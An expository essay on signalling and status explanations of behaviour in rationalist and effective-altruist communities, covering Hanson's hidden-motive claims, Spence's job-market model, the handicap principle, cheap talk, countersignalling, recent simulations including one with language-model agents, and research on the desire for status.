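# Signalling and status-seeking as explanations of behaviour in rationalist and effective-altruist communities

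## What a signalling explanation says, and the communities it is applied to

A signalling explanation accounts for what people do by what it shows others about them. Michael Spence brought the idea into economics in 1973 with a model of workers who get degrees to show employers their ability, and biologists use a similar idea to explain the peacock's tail. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extended it to medicine, politics, charity and conversation. Rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities in which he has long had readers, adopted this kind of explanation and apply it to outsiders and to themselves.

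A woman who signs the 10% Pledge publicly commits to give at least a tenth of her income until she retires to whichever organisations she thinks will do the most with it to improve other people's lives, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*. By August 2026, 11,153 people in 118 countries had made the same promise. She may have signed because she wants to help, or because she wants people to admire her. Or she may have a generous disposition, which humans evolved because generosity won their ancestors admiration, and admiration brought them allies and mates.

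The wish to help and the wish for admiration compete as explanations, though one person may well have both, in which case the question is how much each contributes. The evolutionary explanation is compatible with the wish to help because it explains where that wish came from. Concern for strangers can be the only thing on a donor's mind even if she feels it because such concern benefited her ancestors.

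Biologists have a pair of terms for this. A proximate explanation names the feeling or thought that moves a person; an ultimate explanation tells why evolution or culture produced that feeling or thought. Hanson, in *Authentic Signals*, illustrates the difference with food. People eat because they are hungry, and they also eat because without nutrition they would starve, and almost nobody thinks that the hunger refutes the nutrition. Yet one of the commonest objections he meets has just this form: people are not signalling, they are following authentic feelings. Against the charge that the pledger is after applause, that is a fair reply, if her feelings are as she reports them. Against the evolutionary story it is no reply at all. (Nor does it help the evolutionary story, which needs evidence of its own.)

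An ultimate explanation also has limited power to predict behaviour. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, answered him on Econlib (2017) that hunger often is the real reason people eat, and proposed testing this by letting people choose between flavour and nutrition. Many will stuff themselves with food they know is unhealthy, just as most people go to some trouble to have sex without reproducing. Caplan concludes that desire is often the ultimate cause as well as the proximate one. One of his readers pointed out that biologists don't use "ultimate" that way, but his examples still show that people can act on a desire when doing so doesn't serve the function that produced it. Likewise, a donor whose kindness evolved because kindness won admiration may go on giving where nobody will ever find out.

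### Signals, status and hidden motives

A signal is an observable act or trait that changes what others believe about a quality they cannot see directly, such as intelligence, loyalty or kindness. Writers disagree about what else a signal requires. *Some noise on signaling* (2017), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, counts any action, statement or property of a person that gives others evidence about that person, even if it requires no sacrifice and nobody intended it. Scott Alexander's *What Is Signaling, Really?* (2012), which became a standard introduction among rationalists, adds that the parties need not trust each other and that the action must be more likely, or easier, when the information is true. On this view, asking people whether they are clever is useless because self-interested people will say yes either way.

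The economist Noah Smith, who thinks people overuse the word "signalling", quotes Hanson's even stricter conditions in *"Signaling" isn't about signaling* (2015). A signal must not convey its message mainly through the literal meaning of words. Observers must be unable to check the message easily or soon. The message must be mainly about the sender's own features, and these must be features of which more is better, so that senders want to look as good as possible while observers want the truth. The pledger's announcement that she cares about distant strangers fails the first condition. Her payments are a better candidate because nobody can verify that she cares, even though an accountant can verify the payments.

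These differences matter because the word's meaning has drifted. *You can't signal to rubes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, criticised members for using "signalling" to mean showing, pretending or tricking fools, or as an insult to dismiss an opponent. Commenters replied that the post had described only costly signalling, which observers believe because faking it would not be worthwhile, and that biologists use the term more widely. The commenters were right about biologists' usage, but the post's complaint about using the word as an insult is still valid.

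Status is a person's standing in a group, visible in the deference, attention and opportunities that others give them. Signals and status are easy to confuse, since sending the right signal is one way to gain status. Hanson gives the example of social media, where people listen to a high-status person on all sorts of subjects, so others offer opinions on all sorts of subjects to seem high-status. But many signals have little to do with status. The LessWrong entry on signalling lists personality, current mood, beliefs and loyalty to a group among the things people signal. The pledger may only want to show the person she hopes to marry that she keeps promises.

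Hanson uses "hidden motive" to mean a function that drives a behaviour more than the reason people give for it, often without their knowing. He expresses this as "X is not about Y". In *Politics isn't about Policy*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the blog he helped to start, he explains that Y is the function people usually credit with driving most X, but that another function, Z, drives it more. The claim is about which function matters more in most cases, so Y may still play a part, and a single sincere donor does not refute it. In *'About' Isn't About You*, Hanson complains that people tend to respond by defending themselves, as if he had accused them personally.

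80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) introduces an interview with Hanson by recounting the last illness of King Charles, whose doctors blistered his scalp, prodded him with a red-hot poker and forced crushed stones from a goat's intestines down his throat. Hanson suggests that, in addition to whatever medical beliefs they held, the doctors needed to show the king and the public that they had done everything possible. They could have had this motive and still believed in every treatment.

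The phrase "hidden motive" is awkward because it can confuse a behaviour's motive with its function, as a reader commenting under Hanson's post pointed out. Avoiding starvation is the function of eating, but it would be odd to call it the motive of someone reaching for a biscuit. Hanson's book has been described as revealing people's "ugly motives", though his argument is often about functions. Readers who meet the claim that charity has a hidden motive need to know which is meant, because if it is a function, the donor's feelings may be exactly what they seem.

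### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls the pledge a signal may mean that it conveys information about the donor, so colleagues who hear of it think better of her. They may also mean that she pledged in order to convey that information, or that she would stop giving if nobody could see. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The claim that an act conveys information is the easiest to establish and the least interesting, since nearly everything people do around others reveals something about them. Askell imagines a child who eats bread off the floor only because she is hungry. Anyone watching learns that she is hungry. They would see the same behaviour from a second child who eats the bread so that her parents will notice, and from a third who is not hungry but hopes they will offer her sweets.

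Purpose is harder to establish, because it need not be conscious. Askell allows that a flautist may believe she plays for love of the flute while playing partly, without realising it, to seem cultured. Hanson says he is less interested than most people in how conscious the intent is. Economists seldom ask about it when they explain other behaviour, and he suspects people press the question here because it is socially frowned upon to try deliberately to look good. He is also unwilling to excuse people for harms they did not intend, since people so easily overlook what it suits them to overlook. Caplan thinks Hanson has missed the importance of an assumption in standard models, that people dislike sending the signal. Widespread signalling wastes effort on a large scale only if that assumption holds. If people enjoy what they are doing, most of the waste disappears. Caplan has the stronger argument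 about how much harm signalling does, but Hanson can fairly leave intent aside when explaining only why a behaviour exists.

An act can depend on an audience to different degrees. Askell supposes a donor who gives 10% of her income but would give 8% if she gained nothing personally from others' knowing. A fifth of her giving depends on that gain, so the prospect of credit does influence her, but she would still give without it. She is also far less misleading than someone who would give nothing without that gain.

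Askell's supposition is that the donor loses the personal gain, which is different from losing the audience. A person may advertise a donation to make giving normal and encourage others to give, which is the reason Giving What We Can offers for pledging in public. If such a donor had to give in secret, she might well change her behaviour because her giving could no longer influence others, and the change would not be a sign of vanity. Conversely, a donor who pledged partly for the applause may care enough to keep giving without it, so unchanged behaviour would not show that applause played no part. Removing the audience therefore measures an audience effect, a change in behaviour caused by being observed, but does not establish the motive behind it.

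Accusations of virtue signalling tend to ignore all of this. The term means showing moral qualities to others, whether or not the display is sincere. Askell argues that an accuser must mean either that the person has less of the virtue than the display suggests, or that they are acting for personal gain when they ought to be acting for moral reasons. Someone who posts that they hope things will get better in Syria may be guilty of neither, and readers cannot tell from the post alone. Smith goes further and suspects that the label is often "a nerdy way of insulting countercultures". His example is the hipster's waxed moustache, which Hanson reads as a display of devotion to hipster ideals. Smith thinks the hipster probably just likes the moustache.

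### The two communities

In November 2006 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, became the main contributors to a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom 2019) describes its general theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and similar biases. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky also wanted to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety work required, because he had made less progress on it than he wanted. In February 2009 his posts became the seed material for LessWrong, a community blog "devoted to refining the art of human rationality", and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. (The EA Forum's entry dates LessWrong's founding to early March.) Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013. Many core members then left for their own blogs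 or for the growing community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and "rationalists" came to mean this wider network as well as the forum.

Effective altruism developed over the same years around the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to look for charities with good evidence behind them. An early post on GiveWell's blog criticises fundraisers who are sure that their way of helping is best, and expresses the wish that more people would say, "Helping people is hard, not easy." Giving What We Can began in Oxford in 2009 with the pledge. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, followed in 2011 with advice on choosing a career that does good. Many effective altruists read LessWrong and many rationalists give to the charities that GiveWell recommends, though each group has members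 who don't belong to the other.

Rationalists say they seek the truth and try to correct the biases that get in the way. Effective altruists say they help impartially. They hold that a stranger's welfare counts as much as a neighbour's, and that money should go where it does the most good, whether or not the cause is popular or touching. People judge signalling explanations of the two groups against these stated aims. Learning that members care about their standing in the group is more awkward for people who say they argue to find out what is true than it would be for a golf club.

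How awkward a signalling explanation is for a group depends on what the group admires. If members admire people who get things right or who find neglected ways to save lives, then someone who wants their admiration has reason to do those things. A reader of Alexander's introduction argued that when two writers on LessWrong compete to look clever by posting insights, they may wear each other out, but everyone else gets the insights. Status-seeking becomes a problem when members can win admiration by looking right without being right.

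Hanson's blog brought the idea directly to the rationalists, since LessWrong grew out of the blog and took over many of its readers. *Politics isn't about Policy* opens with a list that includes "Talk isn't about Info" and "Charity isn't about Helping", so his targets included the professed aims of both communities. By 2015 Smith was calling him the most enthusiastic promoter of signalling explanations in economics, and Hanson quoted the remark on his blog. That May, Hanson defended the theory on a podcast with Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, under the title *Most human behavior is signaling* (2015). Effective altruists heard it from him at length in March 2018, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him about *The Elephant in the Brain*, his book with Kevin Simler. He warned that a donor who gives to impress must persuade her friends, as well as herself, that the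 charity is effective, and may seem holier than thou to them in doing so.

### What a judge of the explanation has to ask

Anyone judging a signalling explanation of a pledge, an argument or a career needs answers to questions like these.

1. What stops people who lack the quality from sending the same signal? If nothing does, why would observers believe it?
2. Whose good opinion does the sender stand to gain, and why should a person want it?
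3. Which details of the behaviour fit the supposed hidden motive better than the professed one?
4. What would people do differently if habit, ignorance or plain concern for others were the true explanation, and has anyone looked?
5. Who is the audience in the case at hand, and what does it reward? Friends who hear about a donation to a local hospital may admire different things from fellow pledgers, the readers of a forum or a committee that makes grants.
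6. If the explanation holds, does the behaviour still produce the truth or the help that people claim for it, and could the group get more of either by changing what it admires?

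## How a signal comes to be believed

To make a signalling explanation testable, the person offering it has to name five things: who sends the signal, which quality the audience cannot see, who the audience is, what the sender gains if the audience believes the signal, and what keeps people without the quality from sending it too. In conversation, people often leave out the last. Suppose somebody says that a colleague uses long words to seem clever. The colleague is the sender, intelligence is the hidden quality, the listeners are the audience, and their respect is the benefit. But this doesn't explain what keeps less intelligent people from looking up long words and using them too. If they can do so as easily as clever people can, listeners who have met a few of them should stop treating long words as a sign of intelligence.

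The explanation might still hold despite this. Perhaps dull people misuse long words and give themselves away, in which case using long words well is evidence about the speaker. Or perhaps listeners are just slow to learn that the words are no evidence at all, in which case the colleague's trick should work less well every year.

### Spence's job market

Employers rarely know what an applicant can do until some time after hiring them. Spence wrote in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that hiring is therefore often like buying a lottery ticket. He assumed that employers pay each applicant what people with the same visible characteristics are worth on average. He called characteristics that applicants cannot choose, such as age, "indices", and reserved "signal" for those they can change at a cost, such as education.

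His example has two kinds of worker whom the employer cannot tell apart. One produces 1 and the other 2. Either can get a level of education, y, which in the example teaches them nothing the employer can use. It costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. These costs include time and misery as well as fees.

Now suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least a certain level of education, r, produces 2, that everyone else produces 1, and sets wages to match. Workers will choose either no education or exactly r, because anything short of r earns nothing extra and anything beyond it adds cost without adding pay. A less productive worker keeps 1 if he stays away and 2 − r if he studies. He stays away if

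1 > 2 − r, which means r > 1.

A more productive worker also keeps 1 if she stays away, but she keeps 2 − r/2 if she studies. She studies if

2 − r/2 > 1, which means r < 2.

Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At a level of 1.5 the sums are as follows.

| Worker | Keeps without education | Wage with education | Cost of education | Keeps with education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
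| Less productive | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More productive | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which people with the quality send the signal and people without it do not. It is stable because the employer's results confirm the belief that produced them. Educated recruits turn out to produce 2 and the rest 1, so the employer offers the next applicants the same wages. Spence remarks that a student need not think of herself as signalling, since she only has to respond to what education pays.

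The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both kinds of worker the same, whatever persuaded one kind to study would persuade the other, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree, however expensive it was. But a difference in cost is not always enough. Spence gives an example in which education comes only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to keep the less productive workers out, and three units cost the more productive workers more than the rise in pay, so education cannot sort them. A signal may also work for one quality and fail for another. An examination that clever people find easier is good evidence of cleverness but not of kindness, because kind people find it no easier than unkind ones.

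### Waste and pooling

In Spence's example, the employer learns the same thing from a required education level of 1.1 as from one of 1.9. Meeting the requirement costs the more productive workers 0.55 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, and the extra 0.4 benefits nobody. Nothing in the example lowers the requirement, because any one worker who studies less than required gets the lower wage.

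Everyone can lose from this arrangement. If half the workers are of each kind and nobody signals, the employer pays them all the average, 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive get 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after the cost of education, even when the requirement is barely above 1. The more productive can come out ahead only if they are a minority. If they are one worker in five, the average wage without signalling is 1.2. With a requirement of 1.5, they keep 1.25, a gain of 0.05 each, while the other workers fall from 1.2 to 1. Spence concedes that this leaves out a benefit of sorting, which can put the right people in the right jobs. Whether the system is wasteful overall depends on what other ways of sorting people are available.

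Signals can also fail to sort people. In the half-and-half market, the employer might assume that people without education are an ordinary mixture and offer them 1.5, while still offering 2 to anyone with an education level of 1.5 or more. A more productive worker would be left with only 1.25 if she studied and 1.5 if she didn't, so nobody studies. The result is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which both kinds of people behave alike and an observer learns nothing from their behaviour. The same requirement of 1.5 separated the workers before, and only the employer's assumption about people without education has changed. Since no educated applicants ever turn up, the employer never sees evidence that could prove it wrong about them.

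Pooling can also happen when everyone acquires the signal. Suppose the employer offers 1 to anyone whose education falls below 0.4 and 1.5 to everyone else. After the cost of studying, less productive workers net 1.1 and more productive ones net 1.3. Both amounts exceed the 1 they would get by refusing, so everyone studies and the employer cannot tell the two groups apart. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information and serves no function. The requirement persists because anyone who refused alone would look less productive. Someone who suspects that a burdensome custom in a community is a signal should therefore find out who doesn't follow it. If nearly everyone does, members cannot learn much about one another from it, even if each would look bad for stopping.

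What people must do to be believed may also depend on historical accident. Spence imagines men and women with the same abilities and the same costs of study, whom an employer judges separately. Able men might need an education level of 1.1 to prove their ability, and able women a level of 1.9. Both requirements would persist because the employer's experience would confirm each of them. An outsider who saw how much longer the women studied might conclude that they cared more about education. Similarly, two communities whose members are equally sincere might demand very different sacrifices as proof of sincerity.

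### Peacocks and handicaps

Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, had described something similar in 1899. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* he argued that rich people spend so much on clothes, jewellery and idleness because nobody gets credit for wealth that others cannot see, since "esteem is awarded only on evidence". He called such spending conspicuous consumption. It convinces onlookers because only the rich can afford to waste so much. Veblen used the word "waste" for want of a better one and admitted that the spending might benefit the spender. Penn and Számadó point out in *The Handicap Principle* (2019) that he did not explain why the rich don't buy useful things that the poor could not afford either. Paying for a new hospital wing, for example, would prove a person's wealth as surely as buying a yacht.

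The biologist Amotz Zahavi arrived at a very similar idea in 1975 while thinking about why peahens prefer males with tails that appear to make survival harder. He proposed that the tail is a test. A male who has lived to breeding age in spite of it must be vigorous, so peahens can rely on the tail as a signal. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to signals of every kind, arguing that they are reliable because they are wasteful.

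Other biologists were unimpressed. Richard Dawkins remarked that on Zahavi's reasoning evolution ought to favour males with only one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith objected that a choosy female's offspring would inherit the handicap along with the vigour. They might not gain on balance, and in several mathematical models from the 1970s they did not.

In a two-page letter in 1977, Zahavi suggested instead that males adjust the size of their display to their condition, because a display of a given size harms a weak male more than a strong one. Alan Grafen turned this into a model in 1990. Each male knows his own quality and decides how much to advertise, and females see only the advertising. More advertising reduces a low-quality male's chances of survival more than a high-quality male's. The stable outcome is that better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. This is Spence's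 argument, with females in place of employers. Grafen, however, said he had vindicated Zahavi's handicap principle, and wrote that honesty in persuasive signals "necessitates waste". Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi in public, Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, and the handicap principle went into textbooks and from there into popular books on human nature.

Penn and Számadó think that biologists drew the wrong lesson from Grafen. In his equations, males put more effort into display only as long as it benefits them, which is efficient investment and no more wasteful than eating. They stay honest because a low-quality male who advertised like a high-quality one would lose more than he gained. Grafen's honest males do lose something by signalling, but only because he separately assumed that the worst males lose nothing by it. Without that assumption, honest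 signals may be harmless to their senders or even benefit them.

A change to Spence's numbers makes the point plain. Let the more productive workers enjoy studying, so that education costs them nothing, and leave the cost to the others at y. A requirement of 1.5 still keeps the less productive out, since they would pay 1.5 for a rise of 1. The degree is now perfectly reliable and nobody has paid for it. Then let education cost both kinds of worker y. However high the requirement, it can no longer separate them. So a high cost to honest senders is neither necessary for a believable signal nor enough to produce one. (The signals that Caplan had in mind, which waste little because people enjoy sending them, can therefore still be believable.)

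A signal can be believable even when it is equally burdensome for everyone, if honest senders gain more from it. Nestlings beg for food by calling, and a call of a given loudness may burden a hungry chick as much as a full one. The hungry chick gains more from being fed, so calling loudly may be worthwhile for it but not for the full chick. A human group might rely on the same difference when it asks newcomers to sit through tedious meetings. The meetings bore everybody equally, but a person who means to stay for ten years gains far more from belonging than one who wants a quick favour.

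Signalling may also be only partly honest, and a signal that people sometimes fake can still be worth heeding. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which one player, who may or may not be in need, can ask another to give up something valuable. When both handicap signalling and partly honest signalling were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce the latter. With partly honest signalling, some players who are not in need ask anyway, so players who are asked for help give it only some of the time.

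Experiments point the same way, though Számadó is again one of the authors. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the handicap account against its rival in an experiment with human participants. They concluded in favour of trade-offs between what a signal costs senders in different conditions and what it brings them. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) defend the same conclusion for signalling games in general in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. Penn and Számadó go further and say that the handicap principle has no theoretical or empirical support, but whether that is right depends on what the principle means. A biologist who uses the phrase only to say that lying must cost more than it gains can keep everything in Grafen's model. Penn and Számadó allow that this redefinition would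 be harmless if it did not invite confusion, but the confusion has spread well beyond biology and encouraged a bad habit of inference.

### "It is wasteful, so it is a signal"

Observers often conclude that someone who spends time or money for no apparent purpose must be signalling. Penn and Számadó call this mistake affirming the consequent, and illustrate it with the argument that dogs have four legs, my cat has four legs, and therefore my cat is a dog. Even if every honest signal were wasteful, plenty of wasteful behaviour would not be signalling. People waste money out of habit or ignorance, because a rule obliges them to, or because they enjoy things that the observer finds pointless.

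The inference also misses real signals, because honest signals can require little sacrifice. A person who loves statistics can spend a Saturday arguing about regression on LessWrong and enjoy it. Someone who only wanted to look numerate would be miserable doing the same thing and would probably make mistakes that other members noticed. The posts are good evidence of a liking for statistics because a pretender would have faced these difficulties. An observer who learned that the enthusiast had sacrificed nothing might wrongly conclude that the posts signalled nothing.

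Waste is still a reason to look further. If a practice takes much more time, money or effort than its professed purpose explains, something else must explain the excess, and signalling is one candidate. Showing that signalling is the explanation requires evidence that people without the supposed quality would lose more than they gained from the practice. Spence's workers who all study to a level of 0.4 fail that test. Their education is pure waste, but the employer learns nothing from it, because every one of them gains more than they lose by studying to that level.

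### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that takes the same effort or money, usually none, to send whether it is true or false. In Spence's job market, "I am a productive worker" is cheap talk, so it is useless to the employer.

Yet people often rely on cheap talk, and are mostly right to. It works when the sender has no reason to lie. An employer can believe an applicant who says she would rather work nights than mornings, because if she were lying she would end up working nights. Most claims fall between this one and the claim to be productive. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the more closely the interests of speaker and listener agree, the more detail the speaker can credibly convey. When their interests agree only partly, the listener may be able to trust a rough statement ("it's a good charity") but not a precise one ("it's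 the best of the forty I looked at").

Words can be credible even between enemies if the response to them punishes liars. Penn and Számadó describe a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals, each either weak or strong, compete for food. Before any fight, each chooses between two signals, neither of which does it any harm in itself, and one of these comes to mean "I am strong". A weak animal that gives this signal will scare off other weak animals, but it will also end up fighting strong ones. If those fights are dangerous enough, it does better to tell the truth.

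Reputation is another reason to believe plain words, and Spence deliberately left it out. His model concerns people, such as job applicants or strangers on a dating site, who enter the market too rarely to have reason to build a name for accuracy. In a small community whose members read one another's posts for ten years, someone who exaggerates may find that nobody believes her next time, a risk she would not face among strangers. A signalling explanation that treats every statement within such a group as worthless talk ignores this. Reputation only helps to the extent that members remember who exaggerated, though, and it does little for claims that no one can check, such as how much a person cares.

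### Leaving the signal out

Sometimes the people who have the most of a quality don't signal it. In *Too Cool for School?*, Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To (2002) call this countersignalling: people leave out an expected signal because other evidence already shows that they have the quality. The paper begins with familiar examples: the newly rich flaunt their money while families with old money find this vulgar, and middling students answer the teacher's easy questions while the best students are embarrassed to.

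On Spence's assumptions, a signal brings everyone the same reward and is easiest for the best people to send, so if it is worth sending for middling people, the best people should send it too. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To instead allow at least three levels of quality and give the audience some further information about the sender, which is useful but not perfectly reliable.

Adding a third group to Spence's example shows how this works. Excellent workers produce 3 and find education easiest, and the workers who produce 2 are now the middling ones. The employer also sees a reference from each applicant's former boss. Excellent workers always get a glowing reference, middling workers get one 10% of the time, and the least productive never do. If only middling workers study, to a level of 1.2, an employer who knows this pays 2 to anyone with education, 3 to an applicant with a glowing reference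 but no education, and 1 to an applicant with neither.

No worker would gain by changing their decision about getting a degree. A middling worker keeps 1.4 after paying for her degree. Without it, she would have a 10% chance of being taken for excellent and a 90% chance of being taken for one of the least productive, which comes to 1.2 on average. One of the least productive workers would keep only 0.8 if he got a degree, so he goes without and earns 1. An excellent worker with a degree would be taken for a middling one and earn a wage of 2 instead of 3. Not having a degree helps him because it shows that he was confident about his reference.

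The arrangement is fragile. If middling workers got glowing references half the time, they could expect 2 without studying and would stop, and the employer could no longer tell them from the excellent workers. If the employer did not read references, excellent workers would need the degree to set themselves apart from the least productive. Countersignalling thus requires other evidence that reliably distinguishes the best people from the worst but leaves those in the middle with good reason to worry, and the audience must have that evidence. A famous philanthropist may be able to keep quiet about her donations among people who know about them, but strangers will assume she gives nothing.

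Feltovich, Harbaugh and To also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants learned to countersignal. Evidently people can work out the strategy by reasoning or arrive at it by trial and error. The idea is still easy to abuse, because anyone who expects a signal and doesn't find it can call its absence a countersignal.

### Signals whose meaning comes from the group

In all these models, the quality being signalled exists before anyone signals it. That fits intelligence or wealth better than it fits a badge, a catchphrase or a way of dressing, whose meaning may come entirely from how a group treats it. Two models from 2026 are attempts to explain such signals, and they start from very different assumptions.

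In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulated 1,800 agents with a hundred possible signals. Each signal had a fixed cost but no fixed meaning, and was not tied to any quality in the agent that emitted it. Each agent inherited a tendency to emit certain signals and a rule for whether to cooperate on seeing each signal from another agent. The agents met in random pairs and played a social dilemma once. Those that did well left more offspring, with occasional mutations.

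Signals spread in this population when others happen to respond to them by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, a signal that becomes common attracts agents that emit it to gain cooperation but defect themselves. Cooperating in response to it then stops being beneficial, and a newer signal replaces it. The same thing happens in the Snowdrift game, where a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does, the population instead settles on a few low-cost signals and almost everyone cooperates. In all three games, a signal's net payoff predicted how common it became better than its cost did.

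The payoffs show why the Prisoner's Dilemma is the hard case. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates. With the payoffs that Abolhasani and colleagues use, an agent that cooperates rather than defects gains −1 − x in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 − 3x in Snowdrift and 3x − 1 in the Stag Hunt. The first figure is always negative, so if only average payoffs mattered, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma should die out. In Snowdrift it should settle where a third cooperate, and in the Stag Hunt it should take over once more than a third do. Yet in the simulation some cooperation survives even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, apparently because agents with a rare signal are treated well for a while before defectors exploit it. When Abolhasani and colleagues added a bonus for rare signals to their equations, cooperation returned. But they chose the size of the bonus separately for each game, so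 the equations show that such protection would be enough but don't explain how it arises.

Abolhasani and colleagues present this as a complement to the theory of honest signals, but the two lead to different expectations. If a display reveals a stable quality, what a person gives up to make it should depend on how much of that quality they have, and the display can last for generations. If it works only by convention, what people give up should have little to do with their quality, the display's meaning should vary from group to group, and it should lose its value soon after outsiders learn to copy it. One would have to follow a display for years to find out which kind it is.

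The other model comes from *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. It simulates a society of fifty people from Los Angeles, using a language model to generate their thoughts and speech. Instead of calculating payoffs before acting, each agent considers what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do there. The theory is that people acquire status symbols by picking up a pattern from those around them and completing it, without working out what a purchase would prove.

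For five simulated days the agents bought and sold food, clothes, gadgets and accessories. In one version they also went on a first date every evening, after learning one thing their partner was wearing. Luxury goods made up 35% of purchases in that version and 21% in a version without dates. Cross and colleagues repeated the test with invented brands to find out whether brand names in the language model's training data explained the difference. Luxury goods still made up 29% of purchases with dates and 18% without. However, the invented handbags came with the same sort of advertising copy as the real ones, so the agents could have recognised them as luxuries from the copy alone.

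Cross and colleagues also held prices at their opening level. They reason that demand should have collapsed if agents had wanted luxuries because prices were rising. Instead, the luxury share of purchases rose to 48%, which they take as evidence against costly signalling. The result is good evidence that rising prices did not drive the demand, but it is weaker evidence against costly signalling. A Chanel handbag is still expensive at its opening price, and agents with limited money could buy more of them when sellers could not raise prices.

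Their simulation of charity has a similar weakness. Agents chose a large public donation 35% of the time with dates and 26% without. But the main alternative was a small anonymous donation, so an agent that wanted to give more had to give publicly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agents wanted to be seen giving or had picked up a taste for generosity from others. The agents had also learned from human text, in which people comment on one another's handbags and donations. Their behaviour shows that imitation could be enough to spread a status symbol, but not how much of the human appetite for status symbols comes from imitation.

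## Why people care about status

In Spence's model, workers study because employers pay for what a degree reveals. Nobody pays a forum member for a careful essay, and colleagues who admire a woman for pledging to donate don't raise her salary. A signalling explanation of either act needs another reason for people to care about their audience's opinion. Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people want respect for its own sake, but why this desire evolved is much less settled.

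### How common the desire is

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful for their own goals. This excludes obedience out of fear. The review sets four conditions for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being and health as well as passing moods. It must also drive many kinds of behaviour, not be a by-product of another motive, and appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

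"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?", a 2015 review, concludes that the desire for status meets all four of its criteria for a fundamental motive. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with more status reported greater well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of .45. Business students whose standing rose when they moved from school to a job became happier, and those whose standing fell became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's long-term feelings better than having any other need met.

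Status predicted well-being even after researchers accounted for how accepted people felt, which suggests that people don't want status only because they want to be liked. People also pursue respect at the expense of being liked. They advertise their abilities, which makes them seem competent but not likeable, and they avoid asking for help even though asking can make others like them more. The evidence that the desire for status is universal is weaker. Anderson and colleagues admit that there is little cross-cultural research, and much of what they cite concerns how respect affects happiness, not what people do to get it.

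Most of this evidence is also correlational, and cheerful people may find it easier to win respect. Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, report that several laboratories repeated the only earlier experiment on the question and did not reproduce its result. They therefore ran two of their own. In the first, 226 students in groups of five rated one another on the basis of invented personality scores. The experimenters then gave each student a false rating from the group, either 4 or 6 out of 7, and a false average for the other members, also either 4 or 6. Students given a 6 reported greater well-being than students given a 4, and both reported greater well-being when told that the others had averaged 4.

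The second experiment was larger and preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan of analysis in advance. Half the students first wrote about values important to them. Among the rest, only those who got a 4 while everyone else got a 6 were noticeably less happy. Students who outranked their group were no happier than those level with it. If this holds outside the laboratory, many people who signal are trying not to fall behind, like Spence's workers who all get the same useless qualification because anyone without it would look worse.

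None of this shows how much the desire for status contributes to any particular act. Like hunger, the desire for status can be universal without motivating most of what people do.

### Prestige and dominance

People defer to a man with a gun because of dominance, which is status gained through force, threat or control over what others need. They defer to a great violinist because of prestige, which is status that others give freely to people they admire for skill, knowledge or generosity. Some theorists have tried to explain human rank by dominance alone. According to *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), they hold that weaker people give up what they would lose in a fight anyway, whether or not they think the stronger person has anything to offer.

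*Social Status* (2015), an essay by Hanson's co-author Kevin Simler, distinguishes dominance, which a schoolyard bully has, from prestige, which Stephen Hawking had. Simler observes that people avoid the dominant and seek out the prestigious. Dominant people treat their privileges as a right, whereas prestigious people often show gratitude, as when performers bow or Oscar winners thank a long list of people. Staring at a dominant person is a challenge, but performers want their audience to look at them.

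Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested the distinction by having groups of strangers complete a task and then judge one another. Members who intimidated the others and members who shared their expertise both gained influence, but only those who shared their expertise were well liked. In a follow-up, people who watched videos of the groups looked more at both kinds of members than at the rest. That doesn't quite match Simler's account of gaze, although people watching a video run no risk by staring at someone intimidating.

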